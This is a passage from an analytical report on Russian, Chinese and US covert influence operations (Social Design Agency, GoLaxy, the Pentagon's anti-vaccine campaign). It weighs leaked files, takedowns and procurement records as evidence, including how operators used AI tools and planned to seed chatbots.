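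The second leak shows the same chain in use. In *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) found that Zakharova chatted with the firm's staff under the alias Kristin Kiler, handled funding questions and waited for "the go-ahead from SVK". After the first leak, she demanded to know why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed meetings at all, which is good evidence that the notes are real.

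The sums in the affidavit are small. SDA held at least 27 translation invoices, worth thousands of dollars in total. Someone in the Dialog half of the campaign spent $53.12 on three web addresses and a month's subscription to a tool for managing them. These sums can't be compared with the $46.5 million in Clock Tower X's filings, because they leave out salaries, advertising and the bot network.

The files are much more specific about targets. For one project in Germany and France, SDA set quotas of 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. Another plan called for 60,000 comments a month in the two countries. A plan for the United States involved 200 Twitter accounts, four in each state, that were to gain a million followers within a year. SDA also set political goals, such as 20 percent support in the polls for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD).

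Neither SDA nor the presidential administration answered the reporters' questions about the second leak. Gambashidze's only reply in these records comes through a relative in the United States, who told the FBI that Gambashidze knew of the sanctions and had said that "what they say about me is not completely true".

### How the campaign used AI

The FBI found five email accounts that Doppelganger's operators had used to sign up for OpenAI's services, which they used to write and edit articles and comments. Cookies linked one account to Reliable Recent News and another to 37 more email accounts, almost all named after outlets the campaign had invented. The documented use of ChatGPT was therefore mostly on Dialog's side. OpenAI would have seen only the sign-up address and the requests, while the FBI found the link to the 37 accounts in Google's records, which it obtained by legal process.

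Most of the evidence that SDA used AI is in its images and audio. Recorded Future's *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA’s Influence Operations* (2024) attributes to the firm a video campaign with AI-generated voiceovers that began by December 2023. Meta's records also indicate that advertisements attacking American politicians used AI-made pictures and videos. Laine and Morozova describe orders in the first leak, such as "Write a 400-character comment from a 38-year-old American woman", as instructions for the firm's commenters, though they look like chatbot prompts.

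By 2026 the firm was also planning to influence chatbots. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reviewed 73 leaked files for Bloomberg and found plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to shape what people and AI chatbots learn about politics. This is chatbot seeding on a larger scale than the Hanover Institute's 124 reports. One project for Germany, a "self-filling knowledge base", already held more than 200,000 pages, according to the file "Projects 2026". As with Clock Tower X's sites, the page count does not show that any chatbot uses the material.

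### What the firm did in 2025 and 2026

SDA kept operating after the sanctions and seizures. The think tank LibMod reports that the research centre CeMAS again documented Doppelganger's fake news articles before Germany's election in February 2025. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a network still working in much the same way, with Telegram channels and automated accounts on X spreading material from the sites.

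The files from 2025 also describe crimes on the street. In September 2025, someone left severed pig heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. The second leak contains a "Report on Operation Pig's Head" with previously unpublished photographs of the heads before delivery. A Serbian court convicted three Serbs over the attack and found that Russian intelligence had directed them, while the leaked report points to SDA and the presidential administration. Laine and colleagues warn that many of the files have no clear author. The photographs show that whoever wrote the report had access to the operation, but not whether SDA commissioned the attack, helped to plan it or only wrote it up for the client.

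Elections remained the firm's main business. For Armenia's vote in June 2026, SDA planned to use the news site Yerevan One to turn Armenians in Russia against Pashinyan. It also built a wiki that fills automatically, according to Gnida Project's *Disinformation update*, which cites the Russian investigative outlet The Insider. Other files contain plans to influence the spring 2026 elections in Hungary and Slovenia, but these plans are not evidence that anyone carried them out. SDA had also earlier proposed a project in Israel called "Normal Israel". *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) reported that Kremlin-linked operatives were using fake media and invented experts there before the election of 27 October 2026.

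### A vendor's report is a sales document

The first leak includes a video in the style of a film trailer, in which Gambashidze sits down at a computer in a camouflage hoodie while captions advertise "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks". The video is clearly not evidence of what the firm can do. SDA's written reports deserve the same suspicion, because the firm wrote many of them for the client that decided whether to keep paying it. The figures in them fall into four kinds, and each leaves out something a buyer would need to know.

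| What SDA counted | Example from its files | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 33.9 million comments in four months | Whether anyone read them |
| Views | 86 million for one false story | How many viewers were real people, and how many believed it |
| Polls | AfD at 20 percent | What the party would have polled anyway |
| Press coverage | 15 publications about Doppelganger | Whether it helped the lies or warned people about them |

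The comment figure covers January to April 2024 and works out at about 280,000 a day. The firm's records list eight "commentators", so if the number is true, software posted nearly all of the comments. That volume is not absurd, since experts working for the German foreign ministry counted more than a million German-language posts on X from over 50,000 fake accounts in one month that winter. But automated accounts can post millions of comments that nobody sees.

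Press coverage is the strangest of the four measures, because SDA counted its own exposure as an achievement. In one document its staff wrote that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". They then quoted 15 publications that had exposed it, including Meta's description of it as the "largest and most aggressive" covert Russian operation since 2017. The pig's head report also ends with a long list of news articles. Companies and ministries that announce takedowns can avoid helping the firm by publishing the addresses and methods and leaving out superlatives.

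*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) makes the fullest case that SDA's results were inflated. The two researchers, from Lund University in Sweden, studied more than 3,000 leaked documents and concluded that others had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that SDA had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. The scholar Thomas Rid, who also studied the files and discusses them in Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), titled his article on them "The Lies Russia Tells Itself".

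SDA may also have claimed other people's work. In *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, Lyndell (2026) found a folder of press clippings that the firm had compiled for the presidential administration as "the work of the Doppelganger group". It included the false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought yachts, which JD Vance, then a senator, repeated in December 2023. But the English version appeared on a site founded by John Mark Dougan, a former US marine living in Russia, and researchers generally credit that site's stories to Storm-1516. Gnida Project's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* argues that Storm-1516 also coordinated with the presidential administration, so it and SDA may have served the same client. The folder shows that SDA wanted credit for the story, but it doesn't prove that SDA produced it.

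The client also had a reason to exaggerate. Zakharova boasted at a meeting in September 2023 that "our new team" had invented a story about child abductions and that Americans had published it. She had to report to Kiriyenko, who reported to Putin, and both she and Kiriyenko benefited from passing on good news.

Some parts of the files deserve more trust, including admissions that something went badly. Invoices and notes that people took for their own use also do, because they were not written to impress a buyer. EDMO's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty* describes one such admission, the planners' disappointment that Latvia's Russian speakers reacted too negatively to the invasion of Ukraine. After the 2024 European elections, the firm declared "a serious success of the campaign in social networks", but the more informative part of the same document is its analysts' warning that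 far-right victories did not always help Russia. They gave the example of Italy's Giorgia Meloni, who supports Ukraine.

### Whether low reach makes it harmless

Lyndell concludes that the team has had "more failures than successes". Others reply that a campaign can do harm without persuading many people. An analyst at Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that advises EU and NATO governments, told Laine and colleagues that the effects might take years to become visible. That may be true, but no present evidence could count against it, so the same argument could be made about any campaign, however weak.

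The reply is much stronger when it rests on particular acts. Worshippers who find a pig's head at the door of their mosque are harmed however many people hear about it. Pamment, whose report found that Doppelganger's impact had been overestimated, called the newer operations dangerous and "a pattern of reckless escalation". The two judgments are compatible, because the first concerns the online campaign and the second mostly concerns vandalism meant to set religious groups against each other. A false story with a small audience can also matter if that audience includes a senator who votes on aid to Ukraine.

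The evidence favours those who doubt that the cloned sites and mass comments fooled many people. An investigator should still report the firm's intentions and methods in full, because the case for sanctions or for closing its accounts doesn't depend on how many people it fooled.

### Operators of other kinds

Russia also uses operators other than public-relations firms for its influence work. *The Kremlin's New Contractors* (Shekhovtsov, 2025) describes a market for political warfare, and operators with different legal forms leave different evidence.

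In February 2024 Viginum traced the Pravda network, whose articles turned up in some of the chatbot answers that researchers tested, to TigerWeb, a web-development company in Russian-occupied Crimea that is smaller than the Social Design Agency. The finding rests largely on technical traces, such as shared servers and code, and on the background of the company's founder. Investigators can use such evidence to identify who built and ran the sites, which is the second step of attribution, but not who ordered the work. To show that, they would need something like Gambashidze's notes. Without such records, a web developer can always claim to be republishing news on its own initiative.

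The Center for Geopolitical Expertise presents the opposite problem, since a government has named its backer but published little of the proof. The Center is a Moscow think tank founded by the nationalist writer Alexander Dugin, so it could have innocent reasons for publishing political opinions. The US Treasury sanctioned it on 31 December 2024, saying it had worked at the direction of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the Treasury, GRU money helped to maintain at least 100 websites, build a server for generative AI tools and pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server. These details are specific enough for someone to disprove, which makes them more credible than a general accusation, but outsiders can't inspect the records behind them.

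The server also let the Center avoid foreign hosting companies, which might have blocked its work. An operator with its own AI server leaves no sign-up records like those that exposed part of Doppelganger.

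## Reading procurement records and sales documents: China's public-opinion companies

Chinese government offices publish tenders for much of what they buy, and investigators can use thousands of them to study the country's market for monitoring and steering public opinion. Most of these tenders concern what Chinese citizens write about their own officials. The army and the intelligence services rarely publish tenders, so the most detailed evidence on their part of the market is a set of internal documents leaked from one company, GoLaxy. Many of these documents are sales pitches, and readers can easily mistake a description of what a product could do for a record of how it was used.

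### The 2016 directive

In July 2016 the General Office of China's State Council (2016) ordered every level of government to respond to public complaints and count those responses in performance reviews. Officials who neglected the duty faced public criticism and a summons to explain themselves. According to the official English summary, *Chinese government calls for effective response to public* (China's State Council, 2016), governments had to hold a press conference within 24 hours for a serious emergency and respond to other public concerns within 48 hours.

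The directive was presented as a measure for open government, and it instructed superiors to tolerate mistakes by officials who spoke up. But offices had to see complaints before they could answer them within two days, so many bought monitoring services, which private firms already sold. GoLaxy was marketing a monitoring system by 2009, citing the previous year's scandal over contaminated Sanlu milk powder as an example of a crisis that officials should catch early.

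### Who buys, and why there are so many sellers

ChinaFile's *Message Control*, the most thorough study of the tenders, covers about 3,100 tender notices from January 2007 to August 2020. Propaganda departments bought most often, followed by the police, but the buyers also included tax bureaus, hospitals, courts and universities. Most buyers wanted to know what people were writing about them. The traffic police in Lanzhou, for example, wanted the whole internet monitored around the clock for mentions of their office.

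In Beijing alone, about 40 party and state offices each sought their own public-opinion system. Complaints about a hospital are of little use to a tax bureau, so the offices gain little by sharing. Officials competing for promotion also prefer to hide bad news from their superiors, which would be harder with a shared system. The demand for separate systems leaves room for many vendors, including local firms and subsidiaries of state media such as Xinhua and the People's Daily. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (Ong, 2026) puts the industry's revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

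Some tenders ask for "Internet Commenters" to post on the client's behalf, as well as software. During the first weeks of the Covid outbreak, officials hired companies such as Urun Big Data Services to flood Chinese sites with distracting chatter, according to The China Project's *More than just censorship*. One district government in Hangzhou boasted that people had read its fake posts more than 40,000 times, "effectively eliminating city residents' panic". Like the Social Design Agency in its reports to the Kremlin, the district treated view counts as evidence that it had changed people's minds.

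### Why the companies moved to foreign platforms

The German Marshall Fund gives two reasons for the move abroad. The first is that Chinese authorities are extending domestic control to Western platforms. Chinese citizens and emigrants use these platforms, so a complaint about a Chinese city can start on X, and even small cities with few foreign ties now want their suppliers to monitor it. The committee that maintains Tiananmen Square, for instance, sought a company to search overseas media for sensitive mentions of the area.

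The second reason is that Beijing wants to shape opinion abroad, and firms that want more powerful customers offer to help. Beijing TRS Information Technology, a publicly listed company, names the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, among its customers. It also sells election forecasting and a system for managing online commenters. Nobody has shown that the ministry bought the commenting system, and the customer list doesn't show which products it bought.

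Contracts for work abroad sometimes become public. ChinaFile recounts an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica that connected more than 10,000 fake Twitter accounts to a Beijing marketing firm. The state-owned China News Service had hired the firm to increase the agency's influence on Twitter. ChinaTalk's *Selling China's Story* describes two social media contracts between a tourism and culture bureau in Guizhou and the Shenzhen Yishan Media Company. The company's US office could recruit Americans without revealing its parent's work for the Chinese government.

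State bodies also run campaigns themselves, and OpenAI has banned accounts tied to Chinese police. For both officials and companies, methods from the domestic market work less well abroad. A client can have hostile posts deleted from a Chinese platform while hired commenters post in their place, but on Western platforms the commenters' accounts are the ones at risk of deletion.

### GoLaxy and its owners

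The Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation, founded GoLaxy (Zhongke Tianji in Chinese) in 2010. The company's software goes back to a laboratory that opened in 1998.

The Wire China traced GoLaxy's ownership through corporate records. The institute holds 20 percent of the company through its asset-management company, and government entities together own almost a third. The largest shareholder is Sugon, a supercomputer maker on the US export blacklist, which invested in 2021. Wang Huarong, a vice president of Sugon, was GoLaxy's president as recently as August 2024. Customers in the records include the party's internet regulators in Tibet and Qinghai, and a buyer called only "A Unit", a label that military and intelligence agencies often use to conceal their names.

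These records are stronger evidence than a sales pitch. They show who owns the company and who some of its clients are, but not what it did for them.

### How the files became public

In April 2025 a security researcher sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of internal documents, nearly all in Chinese. Goldstein first read them by pasting passages into an AI model, according to *The GoLaxy papers* in The Record. He then brought in Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist who was at first "very skeptical". The university has since published the archive, which Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* describes as an account of one company's influence machine.

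The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the source of the GoLaxy documents was apparently an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions. Someone with a grievance may choose the most damaging pages, but there are good reasons to think the documents are real. Former US officials told the newspaper that American spy agencies had information confirming the company's work for Chinese intelligence and security agencies. GoLaxy removed references to its national security work from its website after the reporters asked for comment.

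### How GoPro is meant to work

The product at the centre of the files is the Smart Propaganda System, which its makers call GoPro. It has four stages.

1. It collects posts and news. The pitch to the Academy's leaders claims eight million sources covering Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States, India and elsewhere. According to the New York Times, the company took in four million posts from X but only 10,000 from Facebook, which suggests that it had much poorer access to Facebook.
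2. It builds profiles of the people who posted. A progress report in GoLaxy's files counts 32 million Twitter accounts and 246 million posts. The software estimates each user's sex, age, occupation, education and location, and sorts users by their political views.
3. It helps staff to write. It can continue a sentence, suggest source material, produce several versions of a text with the same meaning, and draft long articles. An ordinary chatbot can now do all of this.
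4. It posts through fake accounts, which operators manage from one dashboard. Each account has a consistent invented identity, with a language, interests and political leanings, and behaves like an ordinary user before anyone uses it to influence opinion.

Many accounts of GoLaxy connect its GoPro system to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. That connection comes from GoLaxy's public website and applies to its public platform. DeepSeek released the model, R1, in January 2025, while most of the dated files are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The files therefore can't show that R1 wrote GoPro's posts, though GoLaxy could have added it since, possibly without DeepSeek knowing.

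### Grading what the files claim

Claims in such documents fall into three grades. Some describe a shown operation, where there is a trace of the activity itself, such as an account, a post or a finished report. Others describe a claimed capability, which the vendor says is working or in use but for which there is no such trace. The rest describe a stated ambition, which is something the vendor would like to do.

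Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, found the only fake accounts that outsiders have tied to GoLaxy. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* reports that the group confidently attributes four accounts to the company. Engineers whose names and photographs appear in the leaked files had followed or befriended two of them.

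| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy ran four fake accounts | Doublethink Lab's match with its engineers | Operation shown |
| GoLaxy monitored Taiwan's 2024 election campaign | Finished report with the company's name and a date | Operation shown |
| The team runs hundreds of humanlike accounts | Pitch to the Academy's leaders | Capability claimed |
| The Ministry of State Security and military units use parts of GoPro | Pitch, with some support from former US officials | Capability claimed |
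| GoPro answers critics of Beijing in Hong Kong | Pitch | Capability claimed |
| GoLaxy holds profiles of American politicians | Names and photographs in the files | Capability claimed |
| Accounts will divide Beijing's critics before a Hong Kong election | Planning slides | Ambition stated |
| Fake users will trick platforms' recommendation systems | Research proposal | Ambition stated |

Some published accounts claim more than the files show, especially about Hong Kong. Goldstein and Benson made the strongest such claim in a New York Times essay, which also appeared as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025). They wrote that GoLaxy used an "army of fake profiles" to correct opponents of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. GoLaxy's pitch describes identifying more than 3,000 participants and over 100 opinion leaders among 180,000 Hong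 Kong Twitter users and quickly rebutting them, but it includes no rebuttals and names no accounts that posted them. Goldstein and Benson acknowledge that the files contain no examples of AI personas in conversation.

The evidence on Taiwan is better, although it concerns a different activity. One weekly GoLaxy report covers 25 November to 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential election, and counts 634,448 posts and reactions. GoLaxy's analysts tracked how each party's supporters reacted to the news. Their advice included that "our side" should mobilise its online army against claims that the opposition Kuomintang was selling out Taiwan. The report proves that the company monitored the campaign and recommended a covert operation to a client, but not that the client took the advice.

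The files also list data on people in Taiwan, including about 23 million household registration records, roughly one per inhabitant, from closed databases. If the description is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with GoLaxy's statement that its products rely mainly on open-source data.

### The American profiles

GoLaxy became known in the United States for its data on members of Congress, but sources disagree about how many members the data covered. The New York Times reports that the company claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members, and that every one named in the files was a Republican. The Online Citizen describes data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had more than 500 members. One outlet may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a count of members, or the reverse, so anyone quoting the figure should check the original page.

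Neither reading shows what the profiles were for. The files don't show how detailed the profiles are, and many companies keep public information on legislators. A specification from March 2024 gives a better idea of the company's interest. It describes a dashboard for following the US presidential election, with news from ABC, campaign finance data, polls, a map of results and the order in which foreign leaders congratulated the winner. Its designers planned to mark any policy related to China in red. The specification includes tools for searching, monitoring and writing reports, but none for posting.

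Former US officials told the New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy running influence operations in the United States. American spy agencies had been watching the company for such operations, so the lack of evidence is more informative than it would be for an unwatched firm. A small operation could still have escaped notice.

### What GoLaxy denies and what its staff admitted

GoLaxy denies nearly all of these claims. It told the New York Times that it had not built a bot network or tools for psychological profiling, had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections, and had not specially collected data on US officials. It called the newspaper's information "misinformation" and itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise". The Taiwan report directly contradicts the denial about elections, unless the report is a forgery. The denial about a bot network is harder to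 test because outsiders have found only four accounts.

Much in the files suggests that the work was harder than the pitch implied. The presenter told the Academy's leaders that foreign platforms policed accounts strictly and that running fake ones at scale took a lot of money and skill. The presenter said the team had no state project or funding for the work and had taken only the first step of a long march. These remarks also need some discounting, because the presenter was asking for resources.

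Internal papers, which had no such purpose, support the same conclusion. A note from November 2020 records a complaint that the team had too few internet addresses for its accounts to like posts or follow people freely. The plan for 2021 names one leader for account-building and no other staff, but lists several for each of the other research areas. A sales table sets the security team a 2020 target of 42 million yuan (about $6 million), with more than half to come from three salespeople the company had not yet hired.

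Vendors can pick up each other's exaggerations. In one project proposal, a vendor seems to have believed the kind of claims it was making itself. The proposal argues that China needs such a system partly because Cambridge Analytica had played an important part in Brexit and in Ukraine's Orange Revolution. The revolution took place in 2004, about nine years before Cambridge Analytica existed, and the British regulator's investigation did not support the claim about Brexit.

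In the pitch, the presenter said that GoPro had produced "certain political effects in relevant state departments". In the original, this means departments of the Chinese government, so the claimed effect was apparently on the system's customers, not on foreign opinion.

James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, called GoLaxy "incredibly important" and closely tied to the security services, but he too questioned whether it could do what it promised. In Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*, Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expressed the same doubt about AI in influence operations generally.

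### Shanghai Haixun: an operation before a client

Outsiders were the first to find the operation that used the public-relations firm Shanghai Haixun Technology. In August 2022 the security company Mandiant described a campaign, which it named HaiEnergy, that used at least 72 websites posing as independent news outlets in 11 languages. The sites praised Beijing's policies, attacked its critics and relied on Haixun's services and infrastructure. Haixun advertised content in about 40 languages, but Mandiant found signs that the campaign had drawn little real engagement.

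The existence of this operation is established, because anyone could open the sites. But Mandiant could not determine how far Haixun was involved, or whether it even knew of the campaign. A company that places articles for paying customers could carry propaganda as part of its normal business.

Later evidence strengthened the connection to Haixun but did not identify the client. In 2023 Mandiant reported that the campaign had used newswire services to place articles on pages belonging to real American news outlets, and that it appeared to have paid for two small protests in Washington. In November 2024 Google said it had removed more than 600 web addresses linked to Haixun from its news features. Google thought that Haixun and three similar firms might share a customer, but could not say who had hired them.

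### i-Soon: what a fuller leak can prove

The company i-Soon, known in Chinese as Anxun, sold hacking services to Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of its internal files on GitHub, a website for sharing software. They included product manuals, contracts and staff chats. One manual described a system for taking over real people's X accounts and posting as their owners, but the manual alone shows only that the system was for sale.

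The contracts and chats gave investigators much more to check than GoLaxy's pitches did, and prosecutors later added their own records. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors allege that the company sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the police and the Ministry of State Security, and that it charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. All ten defendants were at large when the department announced the charges.

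The prosecutors also say that i-Soon sometimes hacked a target on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer, so a state agency that holds stolen data may not have ordered the theft. An influence company could likewise build accounts or profiles first and then look for a ministry to buy them. GoLaxy's files often read as if the company were looking for buyers in this way.

### Whether GoLaxy is an outside contractor

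For most of what it sells, GoLaxy can reasonably be described as an outside contractor, meaning a firm that has its own staff and premises and can stop working for a client. It is a registered company with sales targets, many competitors, and private as well as state investors. An official who buys its monitoring software has no more control over the company than over any other supplier.

For GoPro, by contrast, the files contain two versions of the same pitch. In one, the presenter speaks for the institute's Key Laboratory of Network Data Science and Technology, and in the other the system belongs to the GoLaxy team. Both describe a team of about 50 people. In the design document for one part of the system, the laboratory supplies the data and servers and GoLaxy supplies the security software. The German Marshall Fund concludes that the company appears to be the commercial face of a group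 of researchers inside the institute.

The chairmanship supports the same conclusion, because both people named as chairman come from the Academy's own research staff. The German Marshall Fund names Cheng Xueqi, who is also the institute's deputy director and runs the laboratory. The Wire China names Yu Zhihua, a longtime Academy researcher and deputy director of a state-backed data science laboratory. The post may have changed hands, and a dated extract from the company register would show whether it did.

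For GoPro, then, GoLaxy is better described as part of a state institute than as a contractor to one. That weakens its claim to be independent of any government organisation, but it does not show who the client was for a particular campaign. The institute is a research body, and in the pitch, project staff ask its leaders for help in winning work from the party's propaganda department, the military and the Ministry of State Security. They would have had little need to ask for introductions if those agencies had already been directing the project.

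An AI company or foreign university considering GoLaxy or the institute as a customer or partner should treat them as one organisation, because data, servers and staff seem to pass between them. But a government that wants to blame the Ministry of State Security for a campaign would still need evidence of an order, payment or message from the ministry, as it would if the vendor were Haixun.

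## Reading platform takedowns and press investigations: the Pentagon and the Gulf states

The public knows about the Pentagon's fake accounts, and those of several marketing firms in the Gulf and Egypt, mainly because social media companies removed them or people who had worked on them talked to reporters. Platforms start with the accounts and work back towards whoever controls them, often stopping before they reach the client, whereas a FARA filing names the client near the start.

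In a takedown, a platform removes a group of accounts that it believes are working together. It may then publish a notice, which usually gives the number of accounts and some sample posts, and sometimes names a firm. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removes such groups for "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) defines this as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at its centre. Meta bases these removals on behaviour rather than content, so a notice alone doesn't show that the posts were false.

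### The pro-American network of 2022

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Both companies gave data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the abuse of online platforms. Their joint study, *Unheard Voice* (2022), described the accounts' activity as the most extensive covert pro-Western effort on social media that open-source researchers had examined.

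Twitter's data covered 146 accounts and almost 300,000 tweets. Some of the accounts belonged to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a messaging campaign that the US government ran openly. The rest were covert, as were the 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts in Meta's data.

In the Central Asian campaign, ten invented news outlets published mostly in Russian, praising American aid and criticising Russia's foreign policy. Fake personas posed as the outlets' administrators and spread their posts to local groups. Several pages gained thousands of followers in their first weeks and later lost many of them, which suggests the operators had bought followers. The accounts typically posted every 15 or 30 minutes, and almost always in the first second of a minute, so software probably did the posting.

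Few people paid attention. The average tweet received 0.49 likes, and only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Two Facebook videos reached hundreds of thousands of views, but one was a news clip about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared their connection to the US military.

The researchers could not tell who had run the covert accounts. Neither platform had shared the technical details of its investigation. Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the "presumptive countries of origin", and Meta listed only the United States. The best public clue was an account that posed as a person in Iraq but had once claimed to operate on behalf of the US military.

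Three months later Meta said it had found links to "individuals associated with the US military". That phrase could cover a serving officer or a contractor's employee, and Meta named no company. The evidence it published was weak. Meta noted that the network posted mainly during business hours on the US East Coast. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory found that posting usually peaked between 12:00 and 18:00 GMT, but those hours are also late afternoon and evening in Tehran and Kabul, when anyone trying to reach people there might choose to post.

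The same Meta report covered Doppelganger, the Russian campaign of cloned news sites. Meta updated its summary on 15 December 2022 to name the Social Design Agency and Structura as the companies behind the campaign (Meta, 2022). It linked the American network only to unnamed individuals. Meta probably knew more about that network than it published, because its staff had confronted the Pentagon about the military's fake accounts two years earlier.

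### The campaign against China's vaccine

In the spring of 2020 the US military began a secret campaign to make Filipinos distrust Chinese medical aid. Reuters uncovered it four years later in an investigation that TimesLIVE ran in full as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). Reuters reporters interviewed more than two dozen people, including officials, military contractors and researchers, and reviewed documents and technical data.

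Jonathan Braga, the general who commanded US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed for the campaign. At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. But in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the diplomats. Soldiers and contractors at an air force base in Tampa, Florida, then used anonymous accounts to attack Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. One post in Tagalog told readers not to trust China because the virus and the vaccine both came from there. Many of the posts targeted Sinovac's vaccine, the first to reach the Philippines.

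US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version for Muslim audiences. Its accounts spread the claim that China's vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law might therefore forbid them. Sinovac has said its vaccine contains no pig products.

Reuters linked two sets of accounts to the military, and its evidence is stronger for Central Command's accounts than for those in the Philippine operation. Its reporters found at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that matched descriptions from former officials who knew the Philippine operation. X then removed the accounts and concluded from its internal data that they belonged to a coordinated bot campaign. This confirms the coordination, but the link to the military depends on what the former officials said. For Central Command's accounts, the reporters read an internal X document showing that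 the company had used internet addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to the command and its contractors in Tampa. X wrote the document for its own investigation, so it had no reason to exaggerate for the press.

Some of the unnamed witnesses had reasons to blame others. The diplomats had lost an argument with the Pentagon, and Facebook's executives had seen the military ignore their warnings. But the most damaging statements came from the military's side. A senior officer involved in the programme said, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." A senior defence official also acknowledged the campaign but declined to give details.

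Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. In June 2021 the Philippines had fully vaccinated only 2.1 million of its 114 million people, and President Rodrigo Duterte threatened to jail those who refused. That low figure can't measure the campaign's effect, because the first Sinovac doses had arrived only three months earlier and concern about a dengue vaccine had made many Filipinos wary of vaccines since 2016.

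### What the Pentagon admitted

The Pentagon was franker with the Philippine government than with the press. In a document dated 25 June 2024, it told Manila that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy in messages to Filipinos, and admitted "some missteps". The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) reports that Reuters reviewed the document, which neither government had published, and confirmed its contents with a source.

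Pete Nguyen, a Pentagon spokesman, would not confirm the document but acknowledged that the Pentagon had distributed social media content about Sinovac. He said an initial review had found the US military "not responsible" for the posts Reuters had quoted, but he declined to tell Reuters whether contractors or other partners had run the accounts. If a contractor ran them, the denial could be literally true and still mislead most readers. An investigator who gets such an answer should ask separately about the military, its contractors and their subcontractors.

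An internal Pentagon audit identified General Dynamics IT, a large American defence contractor, as the primary contractor on the campaign, according to an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the audit. That person, the only source to have described it, said it found that the company had done too little to hide where the fake accounts came from and that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. General Dynamics IT declined to comment. The description doesn't settle whether soldiers or the company's staff wrote the posts about vaccines.

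In February 2024 General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services to the military, so the audit's criticism did not stop the company from keeping the work. The award doesn't mean that the Pentagon still approved of the vaccine posts, which the White House had ordered stopped in spring 2021. A model provider that screened customers only for sanctions or convictions would not learn of this campaign.

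The senior defence official told Reuters that the Pentagon had also changed its rules. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the target country, and the policy restricts "broad population messaging". Outsiders can't check how well commanders follow these rules, because the operations remain secret.

### What the US military is buying in AI

Procurement papers and reporting from 2025 and 2026 show that the US military wants AI for influence work, but they don't show that it has bought a system that writes or posts propaganda.

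The clearest statement of what the Pentagon wants is a US Special Operations Command document, obtained by Biddle, that lists technology the command hopes to buy within five to seven years. The list includes teams of AI agents with specialised roles "to increase the scale of influence operations". The command reasons that events online move too fast for soldiers to respond adequately, and one of its stated aims is to "suppress dissenting arguments". By the grades applied to GoLaxy's files, this is an ambition, but it comes from a buyer with money rather than, as with GoLaxy, a seller looking for customers. The command's spokesman, Dan Lessard, said that people would oversee the systems and make the decisions, and that the command's operations do not target the American public.

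The contracts that have become public are smaller and mostly concern analysis. Aptima, an American defence technology company, announced a first-phase research award from the same command to develop an AI system that tracks how stories spread on social media and how target audiences respond. Such a tool could help detect a foreign campaign or plan an American one, and it is unclear from the announcement alone which use the command intends. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, lists a $1.5 million contract with Stottler Henke Associates for "real-time forensics" of online influence in images and sound. The word "forensics" suggests detection, so this contract is poor evidence of a plan to spread propaganda.

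The Pentagon also asked small businesses for AI-generated "personalities" that would make decoy cellphones seem to belong to real people (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones*). The phones are meant to fool an enemy's AI, so the project does not fit the definition of an influence operation, though it could be mistaken for one. But a vendor that can create convincing phone owners has much of what it needs to create fake social media users.

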